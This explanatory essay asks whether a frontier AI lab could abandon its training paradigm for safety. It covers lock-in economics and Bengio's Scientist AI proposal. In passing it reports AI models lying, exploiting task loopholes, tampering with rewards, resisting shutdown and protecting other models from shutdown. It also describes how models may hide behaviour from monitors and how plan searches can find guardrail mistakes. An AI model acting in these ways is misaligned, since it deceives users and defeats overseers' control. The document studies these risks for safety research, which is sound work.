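# Could a frontier AI lab abandon its training paradigm on safety grounds?

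## What a training paradigm is and what abandoning one would mean

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. They all build their models in broadly the same way. They train a very large neural network to predict enormous amounts of text and other data, then train it further on feedback about its answers and actions, using clusters of specialised chips. This shared method (the kind of network, the task it learns, the data and the machines) is the training paradigm. Some researchers think the gravest risks from AI come from the paradigm itself. Whether a lab could abandon it for a safer one depends a good deal on what counts as abandoning it.

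### How labs make a frontier model

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, or weight, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. During training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), data passes through the layers, the network produces an output, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Most leading models use the same network design, the transformer. Its "attention" mechanism lets the model give more importance to the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words that determine a sentence's meaning.

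Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If p is 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; if p is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. A training objective is the quantity that training pushes a model to increase or reduce, and in pretraining it is the average of this loss over all the text.

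According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, put leading models' training text at around 15 trillion tokens. Caputo also describes the "scaling laws" that have made these runs a tolerable investment. Loss falls reliably as data and computing power grow, so a company can forecast roughly how a bigger run will perform before paying for it. A lab that switched to a new method would start without that forecast.

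Pretraining leaves the lab with a "base model" that has absorbed a great deal but is not yet a useful assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train the model on chosen examples from a particular field. In reinforcement learning, the model tries things and training adjusts it towards whatever earns a higher score. The score may come from people's preferences between answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering, try different strategies and notice their own mistakes. Finally, the lab adds ordinary software around the model, including filters, tools and monitors.

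Outsiders know little more than this outline. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. If a lab announced a change of method, the public therefore couldn't verify it unless the lab also opened its records to someone outside.

Critics of the current training paradigm object that it produces goals nobody wrote. In ordinary software, an engineer can find the line that causes a fault and change it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a trained network has no such line. Its behaviour emerges from an automated process, and they say no one can set the weights by hand to give it a chosen goal or predict with certainty how it will act in situations unlike its training. They conclude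 that a system far more capable than people could pursue ends its makers never intended. As a warning, they point out that models already exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. Whether such faults point to a future catastrophe is disputed, but the premise that developers can't fully control what training produces has support inside the labs. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have, calls the company's training methods "imperfect and imprecise" and concedes that training may unintentionally give a model mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

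### Four degrees of change

A lab can depart from the recipe by a little or by a lot. Four degrees are worth telling apart:

1. The lab drops or swaps one technique and leaves the rest of the recipe alone.
2. The lab changes the training objective, but keeps the same kind of network and the same chips.
3. The lab changes the architecture, replacing the transformer with a different kind of network.
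4. The lab leaves large trained networks altogether and builds its systems some other way.

Labs often replace one training technique with another. Anthropic did so with Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles to guide training. The Decoder reported that the reinforcement learning stage took its feedback on harmful answers from an AI model instead of from people. Anthropic has used techniques from this family since 2023 and reports that its approach has evolved significantly since. A lab can also change one part of its training purely for safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests that developers may want to avoid using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal, because the model could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of dropping it.

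Changing the objective is a deeper change than changing the technique, because the objective determines what training rewards. The leading proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's plan for a model trained to predict honestly and to have no goals of its own. The boundary between the two kinds of change is blurry because, strictly speaking, every new source of feedback alters the quantity that training increases. But a model trained on an AI grader's scores is still learning to earn high scores, just as it was with human graders. It is more useful to say the objective has changed only when the kind of quantity changes, as it would if a lab stopped training models to seek high scores and trained them only to predict accurately.

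In the most extreme case, a lab could return to something like the hand-written, rule-based systems that came before deep learning. Engineers can read such systems line by line, which directly addresses the critics' concern. Deep learning displaced them because it could do tasks that were difficult for them.

These degrees measure how far a lab would move from present practice, which is a poor guide to safety. A lab could replace the transformer with an entirely new network, train it with the same reinforcement learning, and again get goals that nobody wrote. The new architecture would help with the critics' problem only if people could interpret or control it better than the old one. Changing the training objective alters less of the system and bears more directly on that problem.

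A lab abandons a training paradigm on safety grounds when it changes the objective, or something larger, in its main models for the sake of safety rather than performance. Motives are often mixed, and companies tend to describe commercial decisions as responsible ones. A fair test is whether the lab would have made the change if it expected the resulting product to be no better, or somewhat worse.

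### Pausing, withholding and safeguards

Much of what labs do in the name of safety falls outside this definition, including some costly and sincere measures.

Pausing changes when a lab trains or runs its models, but not its training method. While developing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI paused internal workloads that did not meet its new safeguards until they could comply. Pacing is a longer and more deliberate version of the same idea, in which labs slow capability growth without changing how they make models.

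A lab can also finish a model and then keep it from the public. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. Because of the model's large increase in capabilities, the company offered it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. It still planned to release later models, using what it learned from this one.

Safeguards are the easiest to mistake for a change of training method because they alter how the product behaves. But according to Anthropic's system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two products have identical weights, so one training process produced both. Fable 5.1, for general customers, has extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted users. Safeguards can still be expensive. OpenAI reports a "significant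 compute cost" from monitoring GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers have it use tools.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose this kind of measure because they doubted that approaches with potentially stronger theoretical guarantees would be ready in time. They thought it plausible that very powerful AI would arrive by 2030, so they concentrated on protections that developers can easily apply to the existing training process. Their argument for staying with the paradigm depends heavily on that timetable. If a lab had ten more years, the case for slower, more rigorous methods would be somewhat stronger.

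### Three hard cases

The move to reasoning models was a large change, and it can look like the abandonment of a paradigm. Caputo, writing in January 2025, called it a "paradigm shift". Leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest big pretraining runs, the world's stock of text was finite (around 300 trillion tokens on one estimate), and labs were turning to models that reason at length before answering. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gave models a powerful second objective alongside prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that recent gains have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation at the time of use.

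Adding reinforcement learning on top of pre-training still fails the definition, because the labs did it for performance and gave nothing up. OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". From the critics' point of view, the change may even have been a step in the wrong direction, since Scher and colleagues single out reasoning models as especially prone to exploiting unintended solutions. The episode is decent evidence that labs can change how they train models to get a better product, but little evidence about whether they would do so if the product would be worse.

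Mixture-of-experts networks are a borderline case on the other side. In an ordinary "dense" transformer, each layer uses all its weights to process every token. A mixture-of-experts network splits part of each layer into many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Google models that includes both kinds. According to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, the mixture-of-experts version has 25.2 billion weights but uses only about 3.8 billion for any one token. The router chooses eight of 128 experts, and one additional expert is always on. This version scores 82.3 on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 84.3 for the family's larger dense model.

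Switching from a dense to a sparse model is literally a change of architecture, but the network remains a transformer, and the switch is attractive because it saves a lot of computation for a small loss in quality. It would be odd to say that a lab had abandoned its paradigm by rearranging one component to save money, when it can offer dense and sparse models in the same product range. The third degree should cover only a change to a different kind of network, and only when the motive is safety.

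The last case is a lab that stops training and earns its money by selling access to the models it already has. Scher and colleagues propose something close to this for everyone, an international agreement that would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations in a run) but let people keep using existing AI. A lab in this position has stopped using the old method, perhaps permanently and perhaps for very good reasons. But it hasn't replaced that method, and its customers still depend on models with whatever flaws the method gave them. This is an indefinite pause, whereas abandonment as meant here requires the lab to be using a different way of making models.

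The arrangement would also be awkward to sustain. Developers keep deployed models current partly by connecting them to databases of recent facts and partly by continual fine-tuning, which is a form of training. Without fine-tuning, the models would slowly become outdated. Claude Fable 5.1's built-in knowledge, for instance, ends in June 2026.

### What a change would cost

Four terms from economics and AI safety recur in arguments about whether a lab could change its training method, and one invented example can define them all. Suppose a lab has spent $10 billion on research and training runs for its present method and can't recover any of it. It can now keep that method or switch to a safer one. The figures are in billions of dollars.

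| | Keep the method | Change the method |
|---|---|---|
| Future revenue | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Future spending | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Future balance | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Balance including the 10 already spent | −6.0 | −8.5 |

The $10 billion is a sunk cost, meaning that no later decision can recover it. It lowers both columns by the same amount, so keeping the method comes out $2.5 billion ahead whether or not the $10 billion is counted. If the lab had spent $20 billion, the bottom row would show −16 and −18.5, and the gap would still be $2.5 billion. The amount already spent is therefore not a reason to continue, even if it feels like one to the people who spent it.

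The $2.5 billion is different because the lab can still avoid losing it. Suppose $1 billion of it is extra development work and another $1 billion is revenue lost while the new model is unfinished. Together these make up the switching cost, the $2 billion future cost of changing methods. The remaining $0.5 billion is revenue the lab forgoes afterwards because the safer model is weaker. This is an alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time given up by choosing a safer method. The two are better kept separate, even though this definition could be stretched to cover both, because a company starting from nothing would bear the tax but have no switching cost.

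Now suppose the safer method would also save its owner an expected $1 billion in accidents and lawsuits. A new company, for which both methods cost the same to set up, would give up $0.5 billion to save $1 billion, so it would choose the safer one. The established lab would have to give up $2.5 billion for the same saving, so it keeps its current method. This is lock-in, where a method remains in use because leaving it costs too much, even if a better one exists. If the safer method also spared the rest of the world $3 billion of harm, the total benefit of switching would exceed the cost, but the lab would still lose money.

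Past spending should affect the decision only through what it bought. A data centre that could run the new method just as well would be useful whether or not the lab switched, and if the lab could sell its chips, their full price is not a sunk cost. If the new method needed different machines, buying them would be a future cost and should count when comparing the two methods. The cost of switching therefore depends heavily on how much of the lab's equipment and its staff's knowledge would still be useful afterwards.

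## The view that labs are too tied to their method to leave it

On the most pessimistic view, a lab could not change its training paradigm because the present one has become too useful to give up. This can happen without anyone at the lab being reckless. Each year of work makes the method cheaper and better understood, and adds to the supply of chips and people suited to it, so any alternative starts further behind. Economists worked out this logic in the 1980s, using examples such as typewriters and cars, and have argued since about how often it applies.

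### Arthur's model of competing technologies

W. Brian Arthur published the standard model in 1989. Two technologies, A and B, compete for people who arrive one at a time, and each person must choose one and keep it. Half of the arrivals naturally prefer A, half prefer B, and they come in random order. In the version set out in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a person's payoff from a technology has two parts:

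payoff = own value of the technology + (gain per earlier adopter × number of earlier adopters)

Everyone picks the technology with the higher payoff. The gain is positive when a technology improves with use. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the article, Arthur (1983) gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved quickly once engineers had experience with real designs in flight.

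Suppose that people value their favourite technology at 10 and the other at 5, and that each earlier adopter adds 2. One possible sequence of arrivals goes like this:

| Arrival | Prefers | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Chooses | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 7 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 12 | 7 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 14 | 7 | A | 2 |
| 5 | A | 16 | 7 | A | 3 |
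| 6 | B | 13 | 12 | A | 4 |
| 7 | B | 15 | 12 | A | 5 |

The sixth arrival prefers B by 5 points but chooses A, because A's lead of three users is worth 6 points. Everyone after that also chooses A, whatever their own preference, so its lead keeps growing. The lead A needs is more than the difference in preference divided by the gain per adopter, which here is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5, so three users are enough.

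Early luck therefore matters a great deal. When neither technology is ahead, each has an even chance of taking the whole market. A lead of one raises the leader's chance to two-thirds, and a lead of two raises it to five-sixths.

These payoffs don't include risk to outsiders. If every adoption of A did 4 points of damage to people who used neither technology, the numbers in the table would stay the same, and the sixth arrival would still choose A, gaining 1 point while others lost 4.

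Arthur's model assumes that people can't wait to choose, that their payoffs don't depend on what later adopters choose, and that nobody owns either technology or can cut its price. AI labs don't fit these assumptions very well. There are only a few of them, they plan years ahead, and each new model they train gives them another chance to choose differently. They more closely match the situation Arthur considered most common in practice, in which people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, but by the time those conditions change, too much depends on it to switch easily. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of Britain's railways. Similarly, labs may have had good reasons to train large networks while the resulting models were weak, before the serious risks arose.

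### What ties AI labs to the current paradigm

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the most detailed argument from inside a lab that the paradigm will last. They needed a forecast to decide which kind of AI to prepare safety measures for. They assume that the current paradigm will remain the main route to more capable AI for the foreseeable future, but consider that they could be wrong because progress stalls or a new paradigm takes over.

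They think a stall before 2030 is unlikely. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and they cite an estimate that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be technically feasible by 2030. They also give the current paradigm's "first mover advantage" in capital and expertise as a reason to doubt that another paradigm will take over.

They point out that developers have put capital into infrastructure on the expectation that the method will keep working, under commitments that are costly to modify. The cost of training a frontier model rose by a factor of 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2024. They argue that it would be hard to use this infrastructure as efficiently under a new paradigm. They don't measure the loss of efficiency, which would surely vary a lot between new methods.

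Chips may have shaped labs' original choice of method. The AI researcher Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds partly because it suits the machines and software already available. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) gives the example of deep learning, which took off when researchers ran an image-recognition network called AlexNet on graphics chips. Companies then designed chips for neural networks. On such networks, Google's Tensor Processing Unit performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per unit of energy as other processors of its day.

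An advantage of that size can lead researchers to reject a better idea. Suppose a rival algorithm needs half as many operations but can't use the specialised circuits, so it gets only a thirtieth as many operations from each unit of energy. It would use fifteen times as much energy to reach the same result, and most researchers would drop it. Yazdanbakhsh worries that specialised AI chips could narrow the range of workable algorithms too early. But he also notes that chips designed for the transformers of 2020 may soon be outdated if newer models handle attention differently. Labs that have to keep buying new hardware can choose a different kind when they do.

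Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, thinks ownership also mattered. She says there are "many different ways of building AI", and that some use far less power. She argues it is no coincidence that the industry settled on very large models during a decade when cloud computing companies dominated the labs. Those companies could afford such models more easily than smaller competitors could.

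The argument from expertise is plausible, though the evidence for it is thinner. Shah and colleagues say that universities and companies have trained a workforce in the skills the current method needs, and that these people are best placed to have new ideas within it. They cite 6.8 million enrolments in AI courses on the teaching platform Coursera in 2023, which shows demand for AI skills but is very weak evidence about whether a frontier researcher could retrain. In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) describes a mechanism in science generally that probably operates in AI too: a researcher who has spent years mastering one framework loses out personally by leaving it. Funders also prefer proposals with preliminary results, which are hard to produce for a framework that doesn't exist yet.

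Continued progress weakens the incentive to fund alternatives. Shah and colleagues give three reasons: research on an unproven paradigm is riskier, it takes longer to produce returns, and success could reduce the value of what the lab already owns. For example, a hypothetical lab could spend $100 million either on improving its present method, with a 90% chance of a gain worth $200 million, or on a new method, with a 5% chance of a gain worth $2 billion. The expected gains are $180 million and $100 million, so the lab stays with its present method. If progress slowed and the chance of improving the present method fell to 40%, its expected gain would drop to $80 million and the new method would look better. Similarly, in Arthur's model, a technology's rivals can survive alongside it once it stops improving with use.

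The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that if frontier training keeps getting more expensive, the reward for finding a cheaper paradigm grows too, but they still expect the current one to attract the vast majority of research money. Even if a lab did change its method to save money, it would have no particular reason to choose a safe one.

DeepMind defines the paradigm very broadly, as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capabilities, and finding more efficient algorithms. Its two examples of a real alternative are systems that hardly learn and digital copies of human minds. Bengio's Scientist AI would still be a large trained network, so it would probably fall inside this paradigm, even though adopting it would mean changing the training objective. The forecast is therefore good evidence that labs won't return to hand-written systems, but much weaker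 evidence that they couldn't change the objective.

### The QWERTY dispute

The main objection to lock-in stories comes from the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who disputed the most famous one, about the QWERTY keyboard. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes arranged the keyboard in 1873 to stop his machine's typing bars from jamming. Employers bought QWERTY typewriters, typists learned the layout, and teachers taught it. The Dvorak keyboard appeared in 1932 and was reportedly 35% faster, but hardly anyone switched.

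Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined the typing experiments, the ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. If they are right, typists stayed with QWERTY because they had little to gain by switching.

Their broader point is that "lock-in" covers situations that call for quite different responses. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, describe three:

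- A lasting choice does no harm, because the alternatives were no better.
- The choice proves worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- The choice persists although someone knows of a better option and the benefits of switching exceed all the costs.

Liebowitz and Margolis consider only the last a market failure, and they said nobody had convincingly documented a case. They think such cases should be rare because the people who would benefit from a switch have a reason to pay for it. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, but B is better once enough people use it. Arthur expects everyone to choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if somebody owns B, they can subsidise early adopters and recover the money from later ones.

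They also use the history of video recorders to show that a lead can disappear. Sony's Betamax had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years. Then RCA began selling VHS machines that could record for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. But customers could see the advantage of a longer recording time, and a lower chance of catastrophe would be much harder to show them.

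The DeepMind argument has a weakness as a case for lock-in. Shah and colleagues also say they know of no alternative that comes close to matching the current paradigm. If that is true, labs stay with it because they have nothing ready to switch to, not because of the cost of switching.

A defender of the lock-in view can answer that the lack of alternatives is itself a result of lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a model by the economist Robin Cowan in which people learn how good a technology is only by trying it. The popular technology improves and becomes better understood, while the value of the neglected one remains uncertain even if it is superior. A planner concerned with the long term would pay for more experiments than individual users would. Arthur likewise suggests that governments could support less popular technologies, though he warns that it is hard to judge in advance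 which will prove worthwhile.

This answer is difficult to test. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that nobody can know how good electric car batteries would have been by the 1990s if carmakers had been working on them since the start of the century. Electric cars have become much more competitive since they wrote, after heavy investment, so claims of this kind can sometimes be tested, but doing so can take decades and be very expensive. Nobody knows what a safer kind of AI could do if it had received as much money as the current kind.

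### When the harm falls on outsiders

Beneficiaries are most likely to pay for a better method when they are few and know who they are. In the earlier hypothetical example, the lab would lose $1.5 billion overall by changing methods but spare everyone else $3 billion of harm. Outsiders could pay it $2 billion to change and still come out $1 billion ahead, so by Liebowitz and Margolis's reasoning, somebody should arrange the deal. But if the $3 billion is spread evenly over three billion people, each stands to gain one dollar. Most have never heard of the lab, and anyone who has can wait for the others to pay.

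Paul David, the economic historian who made QWERTY famous, gives a more general version of this reply. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) accuses the sceptics of confusing what is profitable for each participant with what would be best for all of them together. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists hadn't adopted the better keyboard if it was better. David considers this test circular because the lack of a correction proves that nothing failed only if one already assumes that markets correct their failures.

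His reply is stronger for AI than for keyboards. An insurance company that switched keyboards would itself benefit from faster typing. If the main benefit of a safer training method is a lower risk of catastrophe, nearly all of that benefit goes to people outside the lab, so a lab's decision to keep its method is poor evidence that changing wouldn't be worthwhile.

Liebowitz and Margolis can respond that they count benefits to the whole of society when they ask whether a switch is worth making, so harm to outsiders is already included. But they also count the cost of organising the switch. If bringing millions of people into a bargain costs more than the bargain is worth, they would say that no feasible improvement existed. They also doubt that governments can always fix what private deals can't. This is fair, but a government can sometimes avoid the bargaining by making a company liable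 for the damage it does.

Third-party harm is also a problem for defenders of the lock-in view, because a lab that didn't bear that harm would be tempted to use a dangerous method even if switching were free. David accepts in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that dependence on the past is neither necessary nor sufficient for markets to fail. Lock-in adds a cost of delay. If the invented lab were liable for all the harm it caused, switching would still cost it $2.5 billion but would save it $4 billion, including the $3 billion of harm to others, so it would switch. If a few more years of investment in the old method raised the cost of switching to $5 billion, even full liability wouldn't make it switch. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, keeping the dangerous method would then be the right decision, although everyone would have been better off if the lab had switched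 earlier.

### The factual claims behind this view

For lock-in to be what keeps labs in their current paradigm, six things would have to be true:

1. A safer method exists, or research could produce one at a realistic cost.
2. Much of a lab's equipment, software and expertise would be worth far less under that method.
3. The current method will keep improving fast enough to make spending on alternatives look wasteful.
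4. Customers and investors would not support a lab through a period in which its models were weaker.
5. A lab that changed alone would lose ground to rivals that kept the old method.
6. Nobody outside the lab would pay for the change or force it to happen.

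## The view that a safer method could run on the same machines

Yoshua Bengio thinks a safer method exists and that a lab could adopt it while keeping most of its equipment and know-how. Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and is scientific director of LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is developing his proposal, Scientist AI. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said the proposal needs only a different training objective and a different way of processing the data. The network could still be a transformer. If he is right, the lock-in argument is much weaker, because a lab's largest investments would still be useful after the change.

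### How training could produce hidden goals

Bengio sees danger in both main stages of current training. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compare reinforcement learning to training a bear cub with fish. The cub does tricks because its trainer gives it fish, but once it is a full-grown grizzly, it can take the fish itself. An AI model's reward is a number in a computer's memory, so a capable enough system could score higher by seizing control of that number than by doing its work. It would then have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

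They cite a proof that, under mild assumptions, this kind of tampering is the best strategy for maximising long-term reward. The proof describes an ideal reward-maximiser, whereas a real network may only learn habits that happened to earn reward in training. The proof therefore shows that training creates pressure towards tampering, but not that a trained network will tamper.

Pretraining has a different problem, which is that a network that learns to continue human writing also learns to reproduce how people behave, and people want things, fear death and sometimes lie. Bengio mentioned experiments in which models disobeyed instructions to protect other models from being shut down. He finds this hard to explain by reward, since protecting another model brings no reward, whereas people often protect their own kind. Imitation is a plausible explanation, although training a model to be considerate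 might have the same effect.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that nobody can guarantee that current methods will fail, but that he finds even a 1% chance of catastrophe unacceptable.

### What Scientist AI would learn to estimate

An ordinary language model estimates which token comes next, whereas a Scientist AI would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given other statements. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest description in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero released in July. They call the network that makes these estimates the Predictor.

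The first step is to label the data. Most text goes in as a "communication act", a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, instead of containing the bare claim. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements get a separate factual label.

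Next, the network learns to explain the records. A second component, the Explainer, proposes possible causes, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. If a record contains a claim, one of the proposed causes must be that the claim is true. The network therefore practices estimating what is true, as well as what someone would say, even in subjects such as history and psychology, where almost all the data consists of people's claims.

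The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining a starting belief with all the evidence:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, Dₙ is the dataset of n records, and P₀ is the prior, or the probabilities before any data. The prior favours simple explanations. Q is the Predictor, and its training objective J(Q) must be zero when Q gives the same answer as Pₙ to every query, and above zero otherwise.

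In an invented example, the query is "Does this drug lower blood pressure?" and the prior probability that it does is 20%, or odds of 0.25 to 1. The data contains a claim by the manufacturer and the measurements from one trial. The manufacturer would make its claim with probability 0.9 if the drug worked and 0.6 if it didn't. The trial would produce these measurements with probability 0.8 if the drug worked and 0.1 if it didn't.

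| Evidence so far | Multiply the odds by | Odds | Probability that the drug works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Manufacturer's claim | 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| Trial measurements | 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8 | 3 | 75% |

The claim barely changes the estimate, because the manufacturer would probably have made it whether or not it was true. If a thousand websites then copied the press release, a network trained to imitate text would get a thousand more sentences in the drug's favour. A Scientist AI should attribute them all to the one press release and keep its estimate near 75%.

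Before releasing an answer, ordinary software queries the Predictor again to estimate how releasing it would change the chance of some specified harm. This check, the guardrail, measures the change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. If that probability is 1% when the answer is withheld and 3% when it is released, the log-odds rise by about 1.1, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

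### Why no goal should form

The main safeguard is a rule Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. Training may score the Predictor only on how well it fits a fixed set of past records, never on what happens after someone acts on its answers. If LawZero later observes those effects, it can add them to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records. The rule also covers the choice between finished versions, so a lab would break it by trying five versions on its customers and keeping the most popular one.

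Researchers have long considered building an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that those researchers expected to train an oracle by rewarding correct predictions about the future. Such a system could score well by making the world easier to predict, and a world without people would be very predictable. A Predictor that only has to fit old records would not score better by changing the world.

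The Predictor's answers would still affect events. If voters trusted it completely, it could predict a win for either candidate in an election and be right. The proposal therefore treats releasing an answer as an action with effects. The Predictor estimates the effects of each possible answer, and separate software chooses which answer to release, using rules that people can inspect.

The paper also gives a mathematical version of consequence invariance, which rules out many hidden aims but not all of them. In a small example, a counter starts at zero and moves up or down at random, and published forecasts slightly change the odds. A Predictor that satisfies the condition can't steer the counter towards +5 from wherever it is, because any pull towards +5 must come with an equal pull towards −5 on the other side of zero. It could still steer the counter towards zero, because the pulls from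 the two sides mirror each other.

A hidden agenda might also enter through a theory that fits the data well but also contains instructions to pursue some goal. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that the prior makes this unlikely, because each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability. Ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely. The researchers added that this threat needs more study.

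### What the theorem assumes and proves

The main theorem in the July paper limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. "Dangerous" means that using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. The result is:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when networks are randomly initialised, before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

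The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that C and R are small is hard. The authors expect C to be small because no training signal favours dangerous Predictors, and R to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes.

Their example is a guardrail on a mental health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need to get 100 harmful messages past the guardrail for each user, which would require 10,000 wrong judgements by the guardrail. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

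The paper presents this number only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent, but the example depends almost entirely on that assumption. A network with one blind spot, such as failing to recognise when a chatbot was slowly making someone dependent on it, could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. The share of such networks might then be closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper acknowledges that its estimate could collapse if dangerous errors barely affect the training loss.

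A second difficulty is that the theorem compares a trained Predictor with random networks in the same loss band. Late in training, those are the minuscule fraction that happen to predict just as well, and they would be highly capable too. Bengio described the guarantee to 80,000 Hours as protection against anything a randomly initialised network couldn't do, which makes it sound stronger than it is, because most such networks can do almost nothing. According to the paper, dangerous Predictors need to be rare in every band, and it supports this with arguments about geometry. Nobody can compute C or R directly. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small.

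The safety case also requires the ideal posterior to be safe behind the guardrail. Even a perfectly honest Predictor will miss a hazard if the data contains no sign of it. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement announcing the paper, accurately calls it "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

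### Guaranteed safe AI, a larger departure

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which aims for something closer to proof. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification.

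Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the usual approach to safe-by-design AI requires a full redesign and a formula that equals 1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise. This could work well for an insulin pump, where engineers can write down a maximum dose per hour. It is much harder for a general assistant, and Bengio considers such a formula essentially impossible to write for matters involving people and society.

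Scientist AI would take a definition of harm in ordinary language and allow for different readings of it. Suppose a safety rule has two equally plausible meanings, and an action has a 1% chance of breaking the rule under one and a 30% chance under the other. The average is 15.5%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would block the action. A lab would get a probability instead of a proof, but it could keep far more of its existing method than a proof-based approach would allow. Either approach can fail if its model of the world leaves out the danger.

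### Whether an agent would bring the goals back

Labs sell agents that carry out tasks, so switching to a product that only estimates probabilities would be hard. Bengio proposes first using the Predictor as a guardrail on existing agents, then building an agent from it. Software would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, then take a suitable one.

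Goals could return at this point even if the Predictor has none. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that choosing plans with a high chance of success might mimic reward maximisation. Suppose a user asks for the plan most likely to keep a website running for a year. That plan might include preventing anyone from turning off the server. The Predictor would not have the goal of keeping the website running, but software that carried out the plan would still resist shutdown.

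The guardrail should reject such a plan, but a search for successful plans is also an unintended search for the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approved one harmful plan in a million, a search through ten million harmful plans would find about ten that it approved.

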